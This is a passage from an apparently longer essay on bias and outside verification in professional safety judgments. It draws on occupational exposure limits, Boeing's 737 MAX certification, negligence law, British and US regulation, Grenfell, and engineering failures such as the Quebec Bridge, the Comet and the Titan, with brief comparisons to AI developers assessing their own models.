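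The limits for two lead compounds in gasoline show how little evidence it could take to change a limit. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's leading medical expert, privately urged the committee to drop both limits. He wrote that he "would not take the risk of subjecting a group of men" to such conditions. In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering lower limits. On April 1 a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed to more than the existing limits had nearly normal lead levels in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and raised both limits.

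Castleman and Ziem acknowledged that other reviewers would have produced a slightly different list of chemicals, and Castleman often testified for workers suing asbestos companies. Their count shows that outsiders could not check many of the limits, but not how many were too high, since an unpublished report can be accurate.

Industry also held most of the available data. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated general workplace hazards, and university researchers depended on companies for funding and access to factories. Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the committee for years, complained in 1969 that the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances was pathetic. If the committee had refused all unpublished information, it would have had to either guess at limits for some chemicals or set none.

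### Whether the limits followed health or existing practice

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits against published human studies that the committee itself had cited. They kept the studies that reported the concentration in the air, the number of people exposed and the number affected. For the 1976 list, this left 158 groups of people and 70 chemicals.

Among people exposed at or below the 1976 limits, 17 percent had been affected. For chemicals whose limits were meant to prevent irritation, 93 of 174 people had been affected. Butyl alcohol, a solvent, had a limit of 50 parts per million, but the committee's own source reported that 25 parts per million had irritated the eyes, nose and throat of most of ten volunteers. Roach and Rappaport repeated the analysis with the 1986 list and found that 14 percent had been affected.

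Roach and Rappaport also found that, in the 1976 data, how far a group's exposure was above or below the limit explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in how many people were affected. But the exposures in the studies explained 26 percent of the variation in the limits, and 61 percent in the 1986 data. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure in the studies cited for it. They concluded that the limits reflected the exposure levels industry had already achieved more than the levels health required.

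The percentages are less precise than they look. One group of 1,182 workers, 4 percent of whom were affected, made up almost half the people in the 1976 total. Without that group, the share affected rises from 17 to 27 percent. On the other hand, many of the effects were mild irritation, and some people would have had a cough or headache without any exposure.

At least part of the link between limits and exposures also has an innocent explanation. Factories usually control a very poisonous gas more tightly than a mild one, so exposures and limits would rise and fall together even if the committee considered only health. The 1986 figure is even weaker evidence, because that search kept only exposures at or below the limit, which itself makes exposures track limits more closely. The strongest finding is that for 21 of the 28 chemicals checked in detail, the committee's own sources had reported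 ill effects below the limit.

### How the standard-setters responded

ACGIH rejected both studies as inaccurate, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011). It revised its written justifications to cite only published literature. But Castleman and Ziem reported that it had not reviewed the limits themselves when it did this, so a limit could remain after its original basis had been removed from its written justification. Members who suspected a conflict of interest were supposed to discuss it with the committee's chair, and the public was not told.

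ACGIH's stated rules are now stricter. Its *Operations Manual TLV CS* (2021) calls for limits based on peer-reviewed literature and a process free of conflicts of interest. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* tells members to separate "analysis from advocacy".

In *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*, Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011) defend the limits. They argue that the limits spared millions of people serious illness, partly because large companies usually cut exposures when they expected a lower limit. They concede that some limits set before 1980 were for chemicals that later proved to cause cancer. Their claim is plausible, but it compares the limits with having none, while the critics wanted to know whether a different committee would have protected more people.

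The government's attempt to update its own limits gives the defenders some support, because a more careful procedure that hardly ever produces a rule can protect workers less than a biased committee does. In 1989 OSHA adopted ACGIH's newer figures, although a federal research institute had presented data suggesting that 98 of them were too lax, as Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport (1991) reported in *Implications of OSHA's reliance on TLVs in developing the air contaminants standard*. Unions and companies sued, and in 1992 a court struck down the update because OSHA had not assessed the risk and feasibility for each of 428 substances. The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog, noted that nearly all of OSHA's limits still dated from 1968.

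### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's airplane

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees held this authority, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. AI companies that judge the safety of their own models have a similar conflict of interest.

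The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the airplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had considered such a failure manageable because it assumed pilots would recognize and counteract it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots on the two flights had to work out what was wrong while several warnings were going off.

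Boeing had some evidence against the assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but it found no sign that Boeing had told the agency.

The committee also found reasons why employees might have kept quiet. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, so drawing attention to MCAS could have cost the company money.

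Pressure is probably only part of the explanation. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react quickly, so an independent engineer might have accepted the same figure. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing's employees had a motive to accept the assumption, and a professional convention made it look reasonable. The evidence does not show which mattered more.

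Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face fines. The agency must review assumptions about human reactions before delegating the related safety work. Manufacturers must tell it about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. In 2024 the FAA tightened its general rules for assessing hidden failures.

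These changes reduced the conflict of interest without removing it. In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing's reorganization had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish the authorized employees through pay and layoff rankings. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority until mid-2028. In September 2025 it also resumed letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some new airplanes, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors.

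### Money, selection and loyalty

Three different mechanisms can bias a professional judgment, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Money is the most obvious interest. Hervey Elkins, a state official who served for many years on the ACGIH committee, wrote in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits far above those in their own plants. For example, General Motors used 0.15 milligrams per cubic meter as its own guideline for lead, while the official limit was 0.20. A committee can deal with financial interests by making members disclose them and by keeping members out of its work on their employers' products.

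The choice of members can bias a committee even when none of them has anything to gain. Castleman and Ziem argue that professionals who worry about the cost of safety are more likely to work for companies, while those who would give workers the benefit of the doubt tend to work for governments and unions. A committee drawn mostly from the first group can set lax limits even if every member votes sincerely. According to DieselNet, Congressman Charlie Norwood made the opposite complaint in 2001, objecting that government employees had too much influence on ACGIH's limits. Disclosure rules do not help much with this kind of bias, because the members have nothing to disclose. The committee needs enough members with different views that they are not routinely outvoted.

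Loyalty makes people reluctant to contradict colleagues they like or will have to work with again. Elkins put his complaint in a letter announcing his retirement, and another member, Hector Blejer, protested against industry bias when he resigned in 1980. Kehoe marked his warning about the lead limits confidential and invited the chairman to lunch. This is what one would expect if people found it easier to criticize in private or when leaving, though it doesn't prove that loyalty kept anyone silent. Secret ballots and reviewers from outside the field would help more with this reluctance than financial disclosure would.

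### When liability leads to too much strength

An engineer's own interests often favor caution. Suppose $50,000 of extra steel would reduce the chance of a collapse by 1 in 10,000, and a collapse would cost $100 million, counting the deaths. The steel prevents an average loss of $10,000, so it costs five times what it saves. But the client pays for the steel, while the engineer could lose her license if the building fell, so she has good reason to specify it. British nuclear operators similarly added precautions to avoid arguments with their regulator.

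Liability can push a company in the opposite direction when following a standard helps it in court. In 1935 a group of American industrialists facing large claims for lung disease planned "authoritative and approved standards" for dust to defend against lawsuits. A company in that position wants a standard that looks strict to a jury but is easy to meet. Predicting how liability will bias a committee requires knowing whether its members fear blame for a failure or expect the standard to protect them.

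### How to tell whether a committee is biased

A committee's makeup is a reason to suspect bias, but its decisions are better evidence of it. Researchers could compare the limits drafted by a manufacturer's employees with the other limits on the list. Suppose an independent body later recommended stricter limits for 30 of the 60 chemicals whose limits were drafted by manufacturers' employees, and for 30 of the other 120. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 1,000. The researchers would still have to compare chemicals of similar age and toxicity, since manufacturers' employees may have drafted limits for the chemicals that were hardest to judge.

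That test would miss a bias that all the members share. To find one, researchers could give the same evidence to a committee with a different makeup. Castleman and Ziem roughly did this by comparing ACGIH's 1986 list of human carcinogens, which had 11 entries, with a German commission's list, which had 17. ACGIH may have been too lenient, or the German commission too strict. To tell which, someone would have to check later cancer studies of the chemicals they disagreed on.

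The direction of later changes to limits can also suggest bias. If a committee's errors were random, new evidence should lead it to raise limits about as often as it lowers them. In 20 changes, for example, 16 or more reductions would then occur only about 1 time in 170. Roach and Rappaport reported that most changes to ACGIH's limits were reductions, which fits a bias toward lax limits. But scientists look harder for harm than for its absence, and societies often want more protection as they grow richer, so even an unbiased committee would normally lower limits somewhat more often than it raised them.

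A committee could easily learn more by asking each company what limit it applies in its own plants. If a company's representative recommends 100 parts per million for everyone else while the company keeps its own workers' exposure below 25, the other members should ask why before they vote.

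## Whether outsiders can check a professional judgment

Committee members can question a company's figures before they vote, but people outside the committee usually hear only that the profession judges something to be safe. A court, a regulator or a resident then has to decide how much to trust that judgment.

### Tugboats without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed a safe anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather around midnight, met a gale off New Jersey the next day, and lost a barge each. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds the evening before the gale. Neither crew heard it, because the only radios aboard belonged to the masters and did not work.

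Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* reproduces a 1932 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand rejected a tug owner's defense that it had followed the custom of the trade, since only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios. Careful people usually do what is customary, Hand wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He reasoned that a radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and that a tug towing half a mile of barges badly needed weather warnings. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing a milder forecast that morning.

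After this case, a trade's custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a court may still find the whole trade careless. Hand could have decided the case on a narrower ground, since he also found that tug owners had no settled custom about radios. In a 1947 case about another barge, he put the reasoning into algebra. A precaution is required if:

burden of the precaution < probability of the loss × size of the loss

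Suppose a radio costs $100 a year and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of saving a tow worth $50,000. It saves $500 a year on average, so leaving it out is careless no matter how many tug owners do the same.

Judges can follow that calculation for a radio, but they can make mistakes when the facts are less familiar. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test people that young. About 1 in 25,000 people of that age had the disease, and the judges considered the test cheap and harmless. But if the test wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy people, doctors would falsely alarm about 1,250 people for every case they found.

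### How far English judges defer to experts

English courts have deferred more to the professions. In 1954 John Bolam fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had given him no relaxant drug, and the staff had barely restrained him. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men*, one psychiatrist at the 1957 trial called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", while other experts thought the doctor had acted properly.

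In *Bolam*, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. The rule spares lay people from settling disputes between experts, and it protects a doctor who takes one side of an honest disagreement. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* notes that the rule is widely accepted as the test for negligence in every profession. An engineer can therefore defend the use of a thin beam by finding responsible engineers who would have used the same one.

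*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this deference. Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old, was in the hospital with breathing trouble. Nurses called a senior doctor to him twice, but she did not come, and he later suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. The hospital's owners admitted that she should have come or sent someone. But she testified that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway, the one step that would have saved him, and the trial judge believed her. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving out the tube would itself have been negligent. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have used one, and three disagreed. The judge had doubts about the three, but he thought that rejecting their view would mean substituting his own for that of medical experts.

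The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his decision but ruled that a judge may reject expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all". Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected experts to have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they could defend. He thought the three had done so, since inserting the tube was invasive and had its own dangers. According to a teaching summary from PolyU, a Hong Kong university, experts must now be ready to give reasons for their opinions.

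The Lords expected judges to use this power rarely. An earlier case, *Hucks v Cole*, shows when they might. A doctor knew that a patient's skin infection could lead to blood poisoning, yet did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same, but the court found him negligent because the risk was grave, the remedy was easy and the doctors' reasons were unconvincing.

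*The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) argues that the judge in *Bolitho* could have preferred the five experts without acting as a medical expert himself, because choosing between witnesses is part of a judge's job. It also points out that the other precedent for overruling a profession concerned lawyers, whose practices judges understand. A judge who knows nothing about soil would probably find it much harder to call a foundation design illogical.

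*Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024) explains that since the 2015 case *Montgomery*, professional practice no longer determines what British doctors must tell patients about risks. But in *McCulloch* (2023) the Supreme Court held that it still determines which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) adds that doctors cannot mention only the treatment they prefer. Patients therefore choose among options that doctors have identified, much as the irrigation district's engineers identified the options when they compared two spillways and no canals.

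### Good practice in place of a calculation

Courts usually get involved after someone has been hurt, while a regulator has to judge safety beforehand. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) holds employers to the same test that nuclear operators face, which is to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer may stop reducing a risk only when the money, time and trouble of going further are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In practice, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors can decide the great majority of cases by referring to established good practice.

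HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law when an employer applies them properly to a relevant case. They include official codes, British and international standards, trade guidance and unwritten custom if it is well defined. Suppose a factory fits a metal press with the guard that a recognized standard describes. An inspector can compare the guard with the standard without estimating how many injuries the guard will prevent. If the owner prefers a light beam that stops the press, the owner has to show that the risk will be no greater than with the guard.

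HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that an employer who fully meets good practice need not weigh risk and cost again, because the people who established the practice will have done so, though the legal duty remains. Outsiders can therefore check whether an employer follows the practice, but not whether the practice balances risk and cost sensibly, unless the people who established it published their reasons. HSE does some of this checking for them before it recognizes a practice. It has to be satisfied that the practice takes account of costs, benefits and risks to the public, and that it removes hazards where possible instead of relying on protective clothing.

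Where one accident could harm many people and the circumstances go beyond what good practice covers, HSE requires the operator to review how accidents could happen, look for further precautions and adopt any that are reasonably practicable. HSE also gives sound engineering more weight than arguments that a failure is improbable. This protects against badly underestimated probabilities, but makes HSE's own decision harder to challenge with numbers.

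The approach can also make standards hard to loosen. In slides on workplace ventilation, Bampton (2025) teaches that controls should be relaxed only in exceptional cases, such as when a substance proves far less toxic than people thought.

### Adequate protection without a number

American law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection". Congress never defined the phrase, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has not defined it by a single number. The commission presumes that a plant that follows its rules provides adequate protection, and decides harder cases one at a time.

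In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it for anything beyond that. If the commission finds a new pump necessary for adequate protection, the owner must install it whatever it costs. Otherwise the commission generally has to show that the pump would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the expense.

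The commission does have numerical safety goals. Since 1986 it has aimed to keep a nearby resident's risk of dying soon after a reactor accident below 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the goal is to stay below 5 in 10 million a year. But the commission does not use these goals to define adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this left the commission without a standard, and in 1989 the same court allowed it to rely on technical judgment case by case.

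In 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 against requiring every plant to prepare its emergency equipment for newly reassessed floods and earthquakes. The majority held that adequate protection did not call for a general rule. Outsiders can read the votes and the staff's analysis, which is more than most code committees offer. But without a stated level of risk, they cannot show that either side's position fell short of it. A numerical definition would let them do so, although the dispute over the *Reactor Safety Study* suggests that analysts would then argue about the calculation.

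### An opinion in place of a fire test

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-story apartment block in London, spread to newly installed cladding and killed 72 people. English regulations required an outside wall to "adequately resist" the spread of fire. Government guidance gave builders of tall buildings two main ways to comply. They could choose materials that each met certain fire ratings, or have a full-size section of the wall burned in a test.

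In 2014 the Building Control Alliance, which represented the inspectors who approve buildings, said that if nobody had tested a wall, a builder could instead submit a "desktop study". In it, specialists gave their opinion, based on tests of other walls, that this one would pass.

Extrapolating like this can be reasonable, but materials in a wall affect one another in a fire. After Grenfell, the government tested seven combinations. A fire-retardant panel passed with stone wool behind it and failed with either of two plastic foams. The Department for Communities and Local Government (DCLG) report on one of those failures states that it covers only the details tested and that a competent person should check whether they match the real building. A resident who sees only the conclusion of a desktop study cannot tell whether anyone made that check.

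The fire engineers at Exova wrote that the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower would have no adverse effect on the spread of fire outside the building, and that a later version of their report would confirm this. They never issued that version, and nobody carried out a full-scale test or a desktop study of the wall. A reader of the original assurance would have had no materials, tests or calculations to check. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the firm bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition.

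The final report urged caution about a newer British standard for extending fire-test results to other walls, and said the government should make clear that the standard was no substitute for an assessment by a qualified fire engineer. The report evidently treated a mechanical rule for extrapolating as more dangerous than an informed opinion.

### Test results that nobody could see

Even a careful engineer would have had trouble checking the products. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) observed that designers depend on reliable information from proper tests, and that manufacturers had corrupted this information. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had known since 2005 that they burned very dangerously when folded into the shape later used at Grenfell, and deliberately concealed this. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a full-scale test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant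 boards that its marketing did not mention. The British insurers' association, ABI (2018), raised a similar concern about tests on walls with reinforcement that real buildings might lack.

The government also withheld the result of a test it commissioned in 2001, in which panels with the same kind of plastic core as Grenfell's burned violently.

It missed another warning after a fire at Lakanal House, a London apartment block, killed six people in July 2009. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, officials ended an investigation by the testing company BRE within weeks. That November BRE tested three types of panel from the building, and all three performed so badly that staff feared a further test would damage their equipment. A BRE scientist told the official in charge of the fire guidance about the burning debris, probably by telephone, and nobody put it in writing. BRE's report that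 month still reaffirmed that the regulations were effective overall.

Professionals also struggled to understand the guidance, which the coroner at the 2013 Lakanal House inquests called "impenetrable". An expert surveyor testified there that certain panels had to resist fire for 30 minutes, then said 120, and the next day said they did not have to resist it at all.

### What Britain had changed by 2026

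In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of most new residential buildings over 18 meters and restricted the use of assessments in place of tests. The ban leaves much less to judgment. In March 2025 the government also removed from its guidance the old British fire ratings for wall surfaces, including "Class 0", which a plastic-filled panel could receive.

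Designing Buildings' *Hackitt review of the building regulations and fire safety, final report* summarizes an official review that found that product testing was opaque, records were poor and residents' concerns often went unheard. The Building Safety Act of 2022 created a regulator that must approve the design of a tall residential building before construction starts. Owners of existing tall residential buildings must give the regulator a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the building is safe enough. Residents have a right to safety information.

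Reform of product testing has gone more slowly. The inquiry wanted manufacturers to give a regulator the full test history of each certified product and to supply, on request, every result behind a claim about fire performance. The government accepted the inquiry's findings in February 2025, but it did not want the same regulator to test, certify and regulate products, because of the conflict of interest. It also promised Parliament annual progress reports, beginning with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026).

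### What each remedy lets an outsider see

The easiest way to let outsiders check a judgment is to record the reasons for it. If Exova had listed the materials and tests behind its statement about the outside walls, a reader would have noticed that Exova had not assessed the new cladding. But people can write down reasons that did not lead to the decision, as the toxicologists may have done when they justified a factor of 100 they had already chosen.

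Independent peer review shows outsiders that a second qualified person agreed with a judgment. Some AI developers, for example, invite outside reviewers to comment on their risk reports. Outsiders still have to trust the reviewer, and they need to know what the reviewer examined. In 2018, a new pedestrian bridge at Florida International University collapsed during construction, killing six people. An independent firm had checked the design, but had analyzed it only for the completed bridge.

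Outsiders can redo part of the reasoning behind a judgment if the test data are published. Few residents could interpret a fire test themselves, but an insurer, a journalist or a rival manufacturer might do it for them. The data have to include failures, because a company that runs five tests and publishes only the one it passed has told the public very little. If experts' past estimates were published next to the outcomes, outsiders could also score the experts' accuracy.

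A safety case gives outsiders the most to check, because it sets out the whole argument and a critic can look for the weakest step. At Grenfell, a safety case would have required someone to claim that the wall resisted fire and to cite evidence for that particular wall. A regulator could have rejected the claim without knowing how to design a better wall. But the regulator has to read the case skeptically, and residents learn little from it if they see only a summary.

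### When paperwork replaces thought

Defenders of professional judgment can reply that this writing takes time from the work that keeps people safe. In *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (2011), a review for the British government, the risk specialist Ragnar Löfstedt reported that some businesses tried to cover every conceivable risk, sometimes at the expense of controlling the significant ones. An engineer who has to justify 200 routine choices may give the one dangerous choice the same two sentences as the rest.

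In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case was a year or two old. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review and found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left many hazards unresolved. The safety case made the aircraft look safer than it was, which may be worse than having no safety case.

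Documentation also causes delays. In 2025 Britain's new building regulator often took far longer than its 12-week target to approve designs for tall buildings. Developers complained that they did not know what it wanted, while the regulator said many applications lacked basic information.

The objection is a good reason not to require the same paperwork everywhere, but it does not excuse the missing records around Grenfell. Those records would have been short: a report of a failed test, a note that Celotex had added fire-resistant boards, and a written account of a telephone call. Engineers cannot write down everything they know, but anyone could have put these plain facts in a letter.

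HSE already limits its demands in this way. According to its *Expert guidance on risk management*, HSE expects a full demonstration that risks are low enough where good practice is not yet established or where a disaster is possible. A builder who uses a standard joist table would have nothing to add. An engineer who vouches for an untested wall would have to name the tests she relied on, list how her wall differs from the tested ones, and explain why she thinks the differences will not matter in a fire.

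## What happens when a technology outruns its precedents

An engineer who vouches for the fire resistance of an untested wall can compare it with walls burned in laboratory tests. She has much less evidence when a bridge is longer than any before it, or when a hull uses a material that nobody has taken to the bottom of the ocean. Her experience is still useful, but she may not know which parts of it apply. The danger is greatest when a project looks like what Vincenti called normal design but has become radical.

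### A familiar bridge made longer

The Quebec Bridge was a cantilever bridge, in which arms reach out from piers on either side of a river and support a section between them. Engineers had built many cantilevers, but this one would have been the longest bridge in the world, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Québec Bridge Disaster*. On August 29, 1907, the unfinished structure fell into the St. Lawrence River, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it.

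Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 feet to 1,800. As a bridge gets larger, its weight grows faster than its strength. If every dimension increases by 12.5 percent, the weight rises by 42 percent, but the cross-section of each member rises by only 27 percent. The stress from the bridge's own weight therefore rises by 12.5 percent. Designers have to recalculate the dead load, thicken the members, add the weight of the extra steel and repeat until the assumed and calculated weights match.

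*Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* faults Cooper for allowing unusually high stresses and for not having the dead load recalculated when the span grew. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, a Royal Commission traced the collapse to the defective design of the lower chords, the large compression members along the bottom of the arm. The error in the dead load was so large that engineers would have had to condemn the finished bridge even with stronger chords.

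The commission also concluded, according to STRUCTURE magazine, that engineers did not yet know enough about steel columns under load to design such a bridge economically. This finding matters more for professional judgment, because careful arithmetic would have corrected the weight, but engineers still would not have known how a chord of that size buckles.

The bridge showed some warning signs. Engineers Ireland reports that the bowing in one compression member grew from 19 to 57 millimeters in two weeks. Cooper and the bridge company at first thought the members had arrived bent or been struck during construction. Norman McLure, the site inspector, disagreed. Cooper finally ordered work to stop on August 29, and the bridge fell that evening.

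### A test that flattered the Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew so high that the air in its cabin had to be at much higher pressure than the air outside, so every flight stretched the metal and then relaxed it. Repeated stretching can crack metal at loads far below what would break it in one pull. Engineers had known about this effect, called fatigue, since the nineteenth century, as Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out, but they knew much less about how to test for it.

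De Havilland's engineers raised a section of Comet cabin to twice its working pressure, then pressurized it repeatedly until it cracked after about 18,000 cycles. But on January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba after only about 1,300 flights. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers modified them to deal with the causes they thought most likely. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet fell into the sea near Naples.

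Government scientists at Farnborough then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 9,000 flying hours. Hansard (1955) records the official finding that fatigue had destroyed the Elba airplane's cabin. The court of inquiry could not be certain about the Naples crash, from which nobody had recovered any wreckage.

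De Havilland's test cabin had lasted so long because of the earlier overload. Doubling the pressure had permanently stretched the metal where the stress was highest, near the corners of the windows. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding metal squeezed those stretched patches, which slowed the growth of cracks. No airliner in service had undergone such a heavy overload, so none had this protection. Aerossurance notes that later British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

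Even a realistic test of one cabin can mislead. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* reports that the Naples airplane had flown for about 2,700 hours, less than a third of what the test cabin withstood in the tank. If fatigue destroyed the airplane, one cabin lasted more than three times as long as another of the same design, and an engineer who tested only the sturdier one would have been badly overconfident.

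Another Comet had broken up earlier, near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the Indian inquiry blamed either severe storm gusts or a pilot who overcorrected for them. That may have been right, but a plausible outside cause gave engineers less reason to doubt the airplane.

The court of inquiry did not blame de Havilland, because the company had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. This is more troubling than a finding of negligence would have been, because it means engineers could meet their profession's standard and still build an airliner whose cabin burst.

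### A hull that nobody had tested to failure

Submersibles that dive thousands of meters usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium. The American company OceanGate wanted a lighter craft with room for five people, so it built the *Titan* as a cylinder of carbon fiber and resin with a titanium dome at each end. On June 18, 2023, the *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing everyone aboard, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive.

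The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) explains why carbon fiber's good record in aircraft did not carry over to submersibles. Air pressure inside an airplane pulls on the fibers, whereas deep water compresses them, and carbon fiber had no record of resisting such compression in hulls. It also gives little visible sign before it fails, while steel and titanium tend to deform visibly first. No national or international standard approved carbon fiber for a submersible's pressure hull.

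OceanGate's own tests contradicted its calculations, according to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a separate report by US accident investigators. A stress analysis of the first hull predicted implosion at about 13,200 meters, but a one-third scale model imploded at 4,200 meters. After people aboard the first full-size hull heard cracking sounds and an employee found a crack, OceanGate scrapped it and designed another. The analysis of the new design predicted implosion at 7,500 meters. One model imploded at 2,800 meters, and engineers stopped the test of a second at 2,500 meters because it was about to fail, so neither reached the depth of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 meters.

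The calculations assumed perfectly aligned fibers, but the models had wrinkles. OceanGate changed its manufacturing process to reduce the wrinkles, building the wall from five one-inch layers glued together. But it never made a model with the new process. The only hull it built this way carried passengers, and investigators later found wrinkles in its layers and gaps in the glue.

That hull survived four tests in a pressure chamber and 13 dives to the *Titanic*. Even if every dive had carried the same risk, 13 successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 21 percent per dive, at 95 percent confidence. The risk was probably rising, since each dive could add to the damage.

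OceanGate had planned to have the *Titan* approved by a classification society, a private body that reviews a vessel's plans, witnesses important tests and inspects it regularly. It dropped the plan in 2018. Dozens of people in the industry signed a letter warning that its experimental approach could end in catastrophe, and one of them recalled Rush replying that classification was "too expensive". OceanGate argued publicly that annual inspections cannot ensure that a crew follows safe procedures, which is true but no reason to skip a review of the hull. A classification society would have had no experience of deep-diving carbon fiber hulls either, but it could still have helped by asking for the missing tests and withholding its certificate until it saw the results.

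Instead of those tests, OceanGate relied on sensors to detect the sound of breaking fibers and measure strain in the hull. Rush chose the levels at which the display turned yellow or red, and no employee could explain to the Coast Guard how he had chosen them. Three of the eight acoustic sensors were probably not working during the 2022 and 2023 expeditions.

On July 15, 2022, as the *Titan* neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive, people inside it and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang. Several strain readings jumped at the same moment. Rush decided that the hull had shifted in its frame. The company plotted strain against time, which made dives hard to compare. When investigators plotted the same readings against depth, the change was obvious. On dives before the bang, the strain followed a nearly straight line as the pressure rose. On later dives, the line bent in roughly the first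 500 meters, a sign that layers of the wall had separated.

The *Titan* returned to the *Titanic* within days, then spent the winter outdoors in freezing weather. About seven seconds before it imploded on its last dive, its crew sent a routine message about dropping two weights.

### Small steps and broken samples

Engineers have successfully gone beyond precedent, and one of their oldest methods is to enlarge a design a little at a time. If an unfamiliar effect grows gradually, they can notice it while it is still small. Test pilots similarly fly a new airplane slightly faster on each flight, and engineers check how quickly its vibrations die away before they approve the next increase.

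The method fails if engineers only note that each version survived. Suppose a slender column can carry twice its load before it buckles. The load that buckles such a column is inversely proportional to the square of its length, so each 10 percent increase in length cuts its strength by about 17 percent. Over three increases, the ratio of strength to load falls from 2 to 1.65, 1.37 and 1.13, and every column stands. The fourth increase lowers the ratio to 0.93, and the column buckles. The three successes would have encouraged an engineer who only counted survivors, though she could have foreseen the failure by measuring the strength each time.

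Small steps also need time between them, because fatigue may take years to appear, and by then a company may have built several larger versions. Some projects skip the steps altogether. Apart from the chamber tests, the last *Titan* hull made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before it took passengers to the *Titanic*.

The surest way to measure strength is to load something until it breaks. A part that survives a test at its working load may be 5 percent stronger than it needs to be, or 500 percent. Breaking it shows how large the margin is, where failure starts and whether any warning comes first. According to the Coast Guard, ASME requires the maker of a submersible window of unusual shape to test five samples to destruction, take a window through 1,000 cycles at full working pressure and hold several others at elevated pressure for 300 hours. OceanGate's first window had an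 unusual shape, but the company skipped these tests, so the manufacturer would certify it to only about 650 meters.

The part broken in testing is never the part that goes into service, so the method depends on the two being alike. OceanGate's models did not meet this requirement because they came from a different manufacturing process. A small sample can also miss a rare flaw. If 1 window in 10 has a serious defect, five tested windows will all be sound 59 percent of the time.

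### Measuring while there is still time to act

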